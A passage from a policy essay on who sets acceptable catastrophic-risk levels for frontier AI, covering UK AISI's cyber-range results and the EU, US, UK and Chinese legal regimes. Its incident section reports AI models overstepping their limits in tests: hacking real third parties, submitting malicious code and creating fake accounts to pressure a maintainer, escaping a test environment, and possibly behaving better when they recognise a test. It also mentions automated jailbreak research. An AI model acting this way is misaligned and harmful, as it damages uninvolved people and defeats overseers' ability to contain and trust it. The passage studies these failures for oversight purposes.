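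The cost of a test comes mainly from the people needed to design it. UK AISI's most difficult cyber test to date took five months to design, build and secure. Running it was cheap by comparison, since at the median cost per run, the 23 completed runs of the two models that passed it would have used less than $7,000 of computing. Runs may not stay this cheap, because models often do better with more computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

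### Zero Energy and the measurement of capability

That test, Zero Energy, is UK AISI's clearest demonstration of technical skill. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. UK AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy. Each model received a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and had to work out how to do it without human help.

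UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

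An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would do that only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. UK AISI also found that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

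However, UK AISI misconfigured the test and gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models still had no login details, but they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break in from outside. UK AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

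The test has other limits. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems, and UK AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons. But UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner might have produced stronger results.

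UK AISI concluded that its own evidence supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. A public body was therefore able to check a developer's most serious capability claim, but OpenAI had written the threshold and decided what safeguards would make the model acceptable to release.

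The test also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI worked on a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November, and UK AISI published its results on 1 December. Outsiders can't normally obtain a frontier model before its release or use one without its safeguards, so UK AISI could not have run the same test on the same schedule if OpenAI had refused.

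Anyone can download open-weight models, so the institute has more freedom to test them. It found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. A government can make this kind of measurement without a developer's permission, but only for models that are somewhat behind the frontier.

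### Keeping up with the models

UK AISI expected the Zero Energy cyber simulation to remain difficult for much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the institute's toughest cyber tests the first time it ran them. As recently as April, no model had finished The Last Ones, an easier simulation with a deliberately planted attack route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it.

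The institute has also had to revise its forecasts repeatedly. It estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the next generation of models then exceeded that trend.

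Wrong forecasts are a weakness in a body that might one day set limits in advance, but UK AISI found the errors through its own measurements, so they are not evidence that it measures current models badly. A more practical problem is that a test stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it. The two Astra models have the same perfect record on Zero Energy and differ only in speed and cost, so UK AISI will need a harder test to measure the next improvement. If each new test takes five months to build, the institute may have to work on several at once.

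### The July 2026 incident

Capability tests show what a model can do on request, but the risk of losing control of it also depends on what it does without being asked. UK AISI got unplanned evidence about this on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber evaluation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions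 in total by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The institute shares responsibility for the incident. It had deliberately given the models access to the open internet, as was its standard practice at the time, and had switched off some of their safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had also configured some tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) because they did not think models with alignment training clearly needed that instruction.

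An earlier case also suggested that the institute's test environments were less sealed than they should be. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of them had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of a human operator. This case and the setup error in Zero Energy suggest that the institute is better at designing difficult tests than at containing the models that take them. It has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests and has changed its isolation and monitoring.

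Its inquiry into the incident was nevertheless substantial research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original evaluation in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

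Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a safety test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when a developer could dismiss it on the ground that the model believed nothing was real. They argue that a model may hold that belief for bad reasons and act on it in the real world.

Anthropic investigated the incident separately. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised that they were in a test. This matters because better behaviour that depends on recognising a test might disappear in ordinary use. Neither Anthropic, which trained the models, nor UK AISI, a public body, could settle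 the question to the other's satisfaction.

Developers have similar trouble containing their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it came across a set of overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR.

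Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. An outside institute could not have done this without the company's records. The episode shows that developers have an advantage in the amount of internal evidence they can search. It gives less support to the idea that they are better at testing, since the mistakes at Anthropic's partner closely resemble those at UK AISI.

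### Judging safeguards

The institutes' work on safeguards is narrower but still impressive. In February 2026 UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's defences on many different requests. It reported that the technique worked against the best-defended systems. It has also tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents. In October it studied biological models whose developers had filtered the training data to try to keep the models from learning dangerous information. The filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could sometimes undo its effect.

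The UK government says developers benefit from this work. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the institute recommends ways to reduce risk and that its tests have found many vulnerabilities in AI models. The developers evidently had not found all of these themselves, so the institute has sometimes known about vulnerabilities that the companies did not.

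Most of the work, however, is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test it. A successful jailbreak proves that an expert team can defeat a safeguard, but it doesn't show how many of the people who want to misuse a model would manage it, or how many of them the developer would catch first. In the earlier worked example, the developer's safeguards had to prevent 80% or 98% of the added successes, depending on the tolerance. Measuring safeguards precisely enough to tell those two levels apart would require a study with realistic users and monitoring, and the developer holds most of the data.

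A version of GPT-6.2 Astra got perfect scores when UK AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the safeguards off. OpenAI launched the model with tighter limits on high-risk cybersecurity help than that version had, and it vets people who want broader access. The public cannot learn from the scores how much those limits reduce the risk.

UK AISI is not confident about safeguards for future models. It wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, and the government published the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's assessment that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If that is right, nobody knows whether these methods will work for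 those systems, so a developer can't use a government's lack of this knowledge as a reason why it, and not the government, should judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### From test results to a probability of harm

Estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe requires much more than test scores. For cyberattacks, a simple estimate would multiply three numbers: how many capable groups make a serious attempt each year, how often an attempt succeeds against a real target, and how often a success causes catastrophic damage. Zero Energy provides only indirect evidence about the second number and none about the other two. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the simulated network is probably between 78% and 100%. Against a real company with an active security team, it might be 50% or 1%, and the number of serious attempts each year could be ten or several thousand. Another hundred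 runs on the same network would therefore barely narrow the final estimate.

As Zorz notes, UK AISI's test also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That quantity is the closest to the *s* of the worked example. To measure it, an institute would need to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, as in the laboratory trial described earlier.

Governments have some of the missing information. Security agencies such as the NCSC track attackers and investigate breaches, and some of what they know is secret. Developers have records of how customers use their models, including customers whose accounts they have closed. Neither can estimate misuse well without the other's data. The best estimate would probably come from a public body with a right to see company records, or from a developer with access to classified intelligence, and the public body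 would have less reason to prefer a low estimate.

Even then the estimate would be rough. Aviation regulators can compare their predictions with decades of accident records, but nobody, including developers, has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Developers may have good private estimates, but if so, they could publish them and let UK AISI check them, as it checked OpenAI's Critical rating.

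The institutes have not taken on choosing a risk tolerance. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating and understanding the capabilities of frontier models and revealing potential risks before they reach the public, which amounts to advising whoever makes the decision. Developers choose a tolerance every time they release a model, though mostly implicitly. This practice doesn't make them experts, because they rarely learn whether they chose well.

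If an institute took on that task, it would need closer ties to elected politicians than UK AISI has shown. In a letter to de Zoete, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that a meeting it requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When the institute replied, it offered a date during the parliamentary recess. This is a minor lapse for a research organisation, but would be more serious for a body that decided how much catastrophic risk the public should bear.

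### Evaluators inside the companies

If public bodies lack access, private evaluators might supply some of the expertise in the meantime. This would weaken another premise of the interim argument, that developers are the next best choice after a competent public body. Until recently, outside evaluators had too little access to fill that role. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. A 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found no sign that METR had received special access since then.

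METR did not regard those early tests as oversight either. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* calls them informal pilots and asks people not to say that METR audited either model. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, so METR had no right to tell the public what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release.

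The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic improved in stages. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. For this review, METR saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on evidence the public cannot see.

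In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

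These arrangements address the weakness the institutes find hardest to overcome. An evaluator inside a company can read internal discussions, look for incidents the company missed and ask why it reached a decision. Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluator has examined anything, as when Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while preparing material to share.

People disagree about whether such evaluators are independent. Doubts about METR go back at least to 2023, when online critics pointed out that a major funder of its parent organisation had family ties to Anthropic's leadership. A more general objection is that the developer invites evaluators in, agrees what they may examine and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.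 METR also relies on companies for free access and usage, which it needs for other research as well as evaluations.

METR can answer part of this. It has raised large commitments, it publishes the principles on which it works with companies, and it now has permission to publish criticism, which it lacked in 2023. The limits on publication also have legitimate purposes. A report on a company's security might help thieves steal the model, and METR has had security problems of its own. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

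A reader of a redacted report can't tell whether a passage was removed to protect a trade secret or to hide a weak argument. Delaying a report can also make it useless for the decision it concerns, because a developer may move from final tests to release within a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A public body could reduce both problems by receiving the full report immediately, even if the public had to wait for an edited version.

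Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Their daily work is similar, but a bank examiner works for a public regulator, and the bank cannot choose the examiner, limit the inspection to agreed topics or end it. METR's employees have comparable access because Anthropic decided to grant it.

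## Does any public body have the legal power to set the level?

METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish a critical report, but they can't stop a release. A public body can stop one only if the law gives it the power. The laws and agreements that now cover frontier AI differ on who sets the risk tolerance, who checks whether the developer keeps to it, and who can stop a model that exceeds it. A public body may have only some of these powers. For example, an agency might be able to withdraw a model without ever having said how much risk it would accept.

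The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Who writes the risk tolerance? | Who checks? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The developer, under a general duty to mitigate risk | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission, within the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | In force | The developer; the law defines only the harm | State emergency office and attorney general | Nobody under this law |
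| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | The developer | A new state office and the attorney general | Nobody under this law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The latest of the three state measures | The developer | Independent auditors | No blocking power among its main elements |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | The developer | Federal testers, for cyber abilities | Nobody under the order |
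| Great American AI Act | Draft | – | – | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer | An auditor hired by the developer, and a committee of its board | The developer |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier AI | The developer | UK AISI, by agreement | Nobody with a specific power |
| China | Binding rules for public services | The state for banned content, the developer for catastrophic risk | The internet regulator | The internet regulator, for public services |
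| US Federal Trade Commission | Existing powers; inquiry open | The commission or a court, case by case | The commission | The commission or a court, by order |
| Negligence law | Existing | A judge or jury, after the harm | Experts for each side | Usually nobody; the remedy is compensation |
| California lawsuit of November 2026 | Pending | A judge, if the plaintiffs win | The court | The court, by injunction |

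No public body in the table has written down an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The bodies differ more in the last column, where the European Commission has the clearest power to take a frontier model off the market because of catastrophic risk.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

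Most large developers rely on the voluntary *Code of Practice*, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate a model's abilities. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

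The Code requires signatories to have capability thresholds but lets them decide how much risk to accept. They may express their risk estimates in words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. One company could accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could describe their models' risks as unlikely and acceptable.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that providers determine the acceptable level themselves. It considers the duty to define the tiers beforehand an important safeguard because it stops a company from adjusting its tolerance to suit a particular release. This is only partly right, since the Code also lets companies update their frameworks. But a company that does so must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If xAI dropped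 a set of thresholds from a confirmed framework today, as it dropped those in its draft in 2025, the AI Office would at least receive an explanation.

The AI Office also receives a Model Report on each new model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its similar wording from this requirement. However, the company only has to provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market, so the AI Office might first read the justification on the day of release. The Code therefore gives the AI Office a right to review the company's decision but does not require the company to get approval first.

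The Commission has been able to enforce the *EU AI Act*'s rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally require the provider to make changes. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules, so a developer doesn't face 27 national regulators with different views of acceptable risk.

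The final power is surprisingly mildly worded. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request mitigation measures if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. But a provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. That is a strong reason to comply, though a company that expected to earn much more from the model might be tempted to pay.

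Article 93 also gives the Commission a way to set a risk tolerance without writing a general rule. During a dialogue with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If a developer offered to keep the added risk from biological weapons below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer's own figure would become a legal limit. The Commission could then ask the developer's competitors why they could not offer the same.

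Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does. Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information.

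### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their extra duties. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over specific incidents. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has not yet recalled a model.

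Those incidents raised doubt about how far the law reaches, because the models were still in testing when they broke into real systems. The Commission maintains that developers must assess and mitigate risks from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and a company can't withdraw a model from the market before releasing it.

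The Commission has a reasonable answer for some of these cases. Models that a company never releases to the public may still fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Article 93 also lets the Commission request safeguards as well as withdrawals. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might require a developer to restrict a model's internet access until it had fixed a safety problem. But he also pointed out that a developer could easily avoid a market ban by shutting down one model and switching to another.

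Supervision also depends on what developers disclose, because the AI Office can demand records but has to know about an incident before it can ask about it. Soares says that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Speed is another weakness. Lord Tarassenko assumed a pace of three generations of frontier models a year. At that pace, if the AI Office took six months to request documents, evaluate a model and negotiate safeguards, it would finish about one and a half generations later. The Office would do better to review a developer's method for accepting risk, which carries over to the next model, than to review each model separately.

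### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes its main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The legislature specified how severe the harm must be, but not how probable, beyond requiring that the risk be "material".

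Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds it chooses itself. The state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, but nobody can use the law to block a release.

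This arrangement favors developers that promise less. A developer that promises to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 and fails has violated the law, while one that promises only to stay below 1 in 1,000 and succeeds has complied, even though its model may be far more dangerous. A framework without any number carries even less legal risk for the company, because the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. SB 53 helps the public see what developers have promised and punishes false statements about catastrophic risk, but it puts little pressure on developers to set a stricter limit.

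New York came closer to setting a legal limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts could have set a risk tolerance by interpreting "unreasonable", as they do in other fields. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the prohibition and follows California's disclosure model. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

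Illinois's SB 315 adds outside verification. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups Illinois with California and New York as states that have built democratic oversight into frontier AI, and describes Illinois's contribution as independent verification of key disclosures. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied its own thresholds. But if those thresholds permit a high level of risk, even a perfect audit will only confirm that the company accepted that risk.

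### The executive order and the White House Accord

The federal government has mostly chosen cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, and EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes its instruction to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on securing information systems. An executive order directs federal agencies but can't give them power over companies that Congress has not granted. Lehane wrote in July that the administration was preparing a framework for testing the cyber abilities of the most capable models, and that tests had begun before it was complete. Such tests can inform a developer's decision about releasing a model, but they don't give the government legal authority over that decision.

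Congress could transfer it, but the Great American AI Act is only a draft, and the FRONTIER Act has not become law either.

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, were not among them. The accord provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but at first it had no dates. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

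| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff group to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

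Each company is to have an auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will apply. The standards are internal, so each company could choose a different tolerance for risk, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government has obtained a timetable for procedures but left the companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Commentators mostly see the arrangement as self-regulation but disagree about whether it is a good one. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation and considers it in many ways a positive step. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils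 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The White House was considering whether to give the voluntary accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). If it did so without changing the terms, companies would be legally required to hire auditors and convene committees, but would still decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

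### Britain and China

Britain's position is almost the reverse of the EU's. UK AISI can measure a model's abilities very well, but no statute gives it the right to see a model before release or to delay its release. When it concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra merited OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, its finding had no automatic legal effect. Other British regulators could act against particular harms under existing law, but none is responsible for deciding how much catastrophic risk a frontier model may carry.

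China's regulators do have power over releases. Under rules in force since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The accompanying technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and at least 90% of its sampled answers to be acceptable.

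A state can therefore set a numerical limit for AI and make market access depend on it. But the Chinese limits mainly concern content that the government considers illegal or harmful, such as subversion and discrimination. Like xAI's refusal target, they don't measure the risk of a mass-casualty attack. The rules also focus on services for the public, so they do less to limit a model that a company uses only for its own research. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026) reports that China's economic planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Those standards could eventually cover catastrophic risk, but they are still only planned.

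### Powers that need no AI regulator

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

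The FTC could bring a deception case without deciding how much risk is acceptable. If a developer told customers that it tested whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, and then skipped the tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. This makes published safety frameworks somewhat more binding than they look, although it again favours companies that promise little.

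An unfairness case would come closer to setting a tolerance. By law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC would have to weigh a model's danger against its usefulness, as Anthropic now does in its Risk Reports. But Congress wrote the test with customers in mind. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer, and no court has decided whether the FTC could count the risk to them.

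### How a court sets a tolerance after the fact

Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care, and courts decide what was reasonable after someone has been harmed. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*).

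In the earlier biological weapon example, the model without safeguards added a risk of 5 in 10,000 per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be at least $10 billion. Filters and monitoring that cut the added risk by nine-tenths, or 4.5 in 10,000, would prevent an expected loss of at least $4.5 million a year. A developer that refused to install them at a cost of $2 million a year would be negligent.

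Suppose that better monitoring could prevent 98% of the added successes, for a further $1 million a year. That would cut the remaining risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, a reduction worth $400,000 a year. Under Hand's formula, the developer could reasonably refuse, because the monitoring would cost more than the reduction is worth. The court would then have accepted a risk of 1 in 20,000 without naming that figure. If the monitoring later cost only $300,000 a year, the accepted risk would fall to 1 in 100,000.

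A court isn't bound by normal industry practice. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although few tug operators then supplied them. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could follow its own framework and match all its competitors and still be negligent. Under the interim argument, developers set their own risk tolerance, but that tolerance protects them from liability only if a court later agrees that it was reasonable.

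But negligence law has serious defects as a control on catastrophe. Lawsuits usually begin after the harm. Victims would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, while the developer would blame the criminal who used it. And a company can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe killed a million people, the loss at $10 million per life would be $10 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a twentieth of that, so it would have a financial reason to treat the harm as a twentieth of its real size. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but insurers would face the same shortage of evidence about probability.

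### The request for an injunction

Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to avoid the delay with a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

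California law allows a judge to prohibit an unfair practice before it has injured everyone it could injure. If the plaintiffs won, the judge would need to define which models were too advanced and what evidence would allow work to resume. A court in one state would then be setting a capability threshold, and implicitly a risk tolerance, for most of the leading American developers.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff generally has to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice. California judges can also refuse an injunction if the case would draw them into complex economic policy that a legislature or agency is better equipped to handle. The companies could argue that Congress should decide because a judge lacks the technical knowledge. They would then be using the absence of an expert regulator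 to keep a court from acting in the regulator's place.

### The circle between expertise and authority

The same difficulty appears outside the courts. Lawmakers hesitate to give an agency power over models it doesn't understand, but an agency without power finds it harder to learn about them. For example, OpenAI's June blueprint would make federal evaluations mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise. In July, OpenAI's Lehane argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. He is right that fifty separate testing programmes would waste the time of scarce specialists. But together, these positions would keep states from doing the reviews because they lack expertise, and delay mandatory federal evaluations for the same reason.

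Legal authority helps an agency learn. An agency that has it can require companies to provide models before release, including without their safeguards, and to hand over records of misuse and near misses that they would prefer to keep private. It may also recruit more easily, because a specialist who wants to influence what happens has more reason to join a body that can stop a release than one that can only comment on it. An official who has to accept or reject a safety case will also find out which evidence is missing faster than one who only reads it.

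Britain shows that a public body can become competent without legal power. UK AISI became one of the world's strongest testing bodies although it could not compel developers to cooperate. Its success depended on money, good recruitment and companies' voluntary cooperation, which they could withdraw at any time. Its knowledge also has gaps where companies tend not to give voluntary access, especially about real misuse and the effect of safeguards in ordinary use.

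The EU passed its law first, which gave it a reason to build expertise, but its AI Office took on enforcement with a small staff. The Commission had proposed more posts for the new tasks before enforcement began, but they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, still told Soares that the Office needed more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

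A legislature can also grant an agency each power as the agency becomes able to use it. An agency needs few specialists to demand documents or to punish a company for withholding them. It needs more to evaluate a model, and still more to defend a recall in court. The EU's three powers roughly follow this sequence. The AI Office receives unredacted reports from all the signatories, so it can compare how much risk each company accepts and how each justifies it, which no single developer can do. The circle is therefore a good reason to limit an agency's first powers, but not to withhold them all.

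### Whether the EU case breaks the claim

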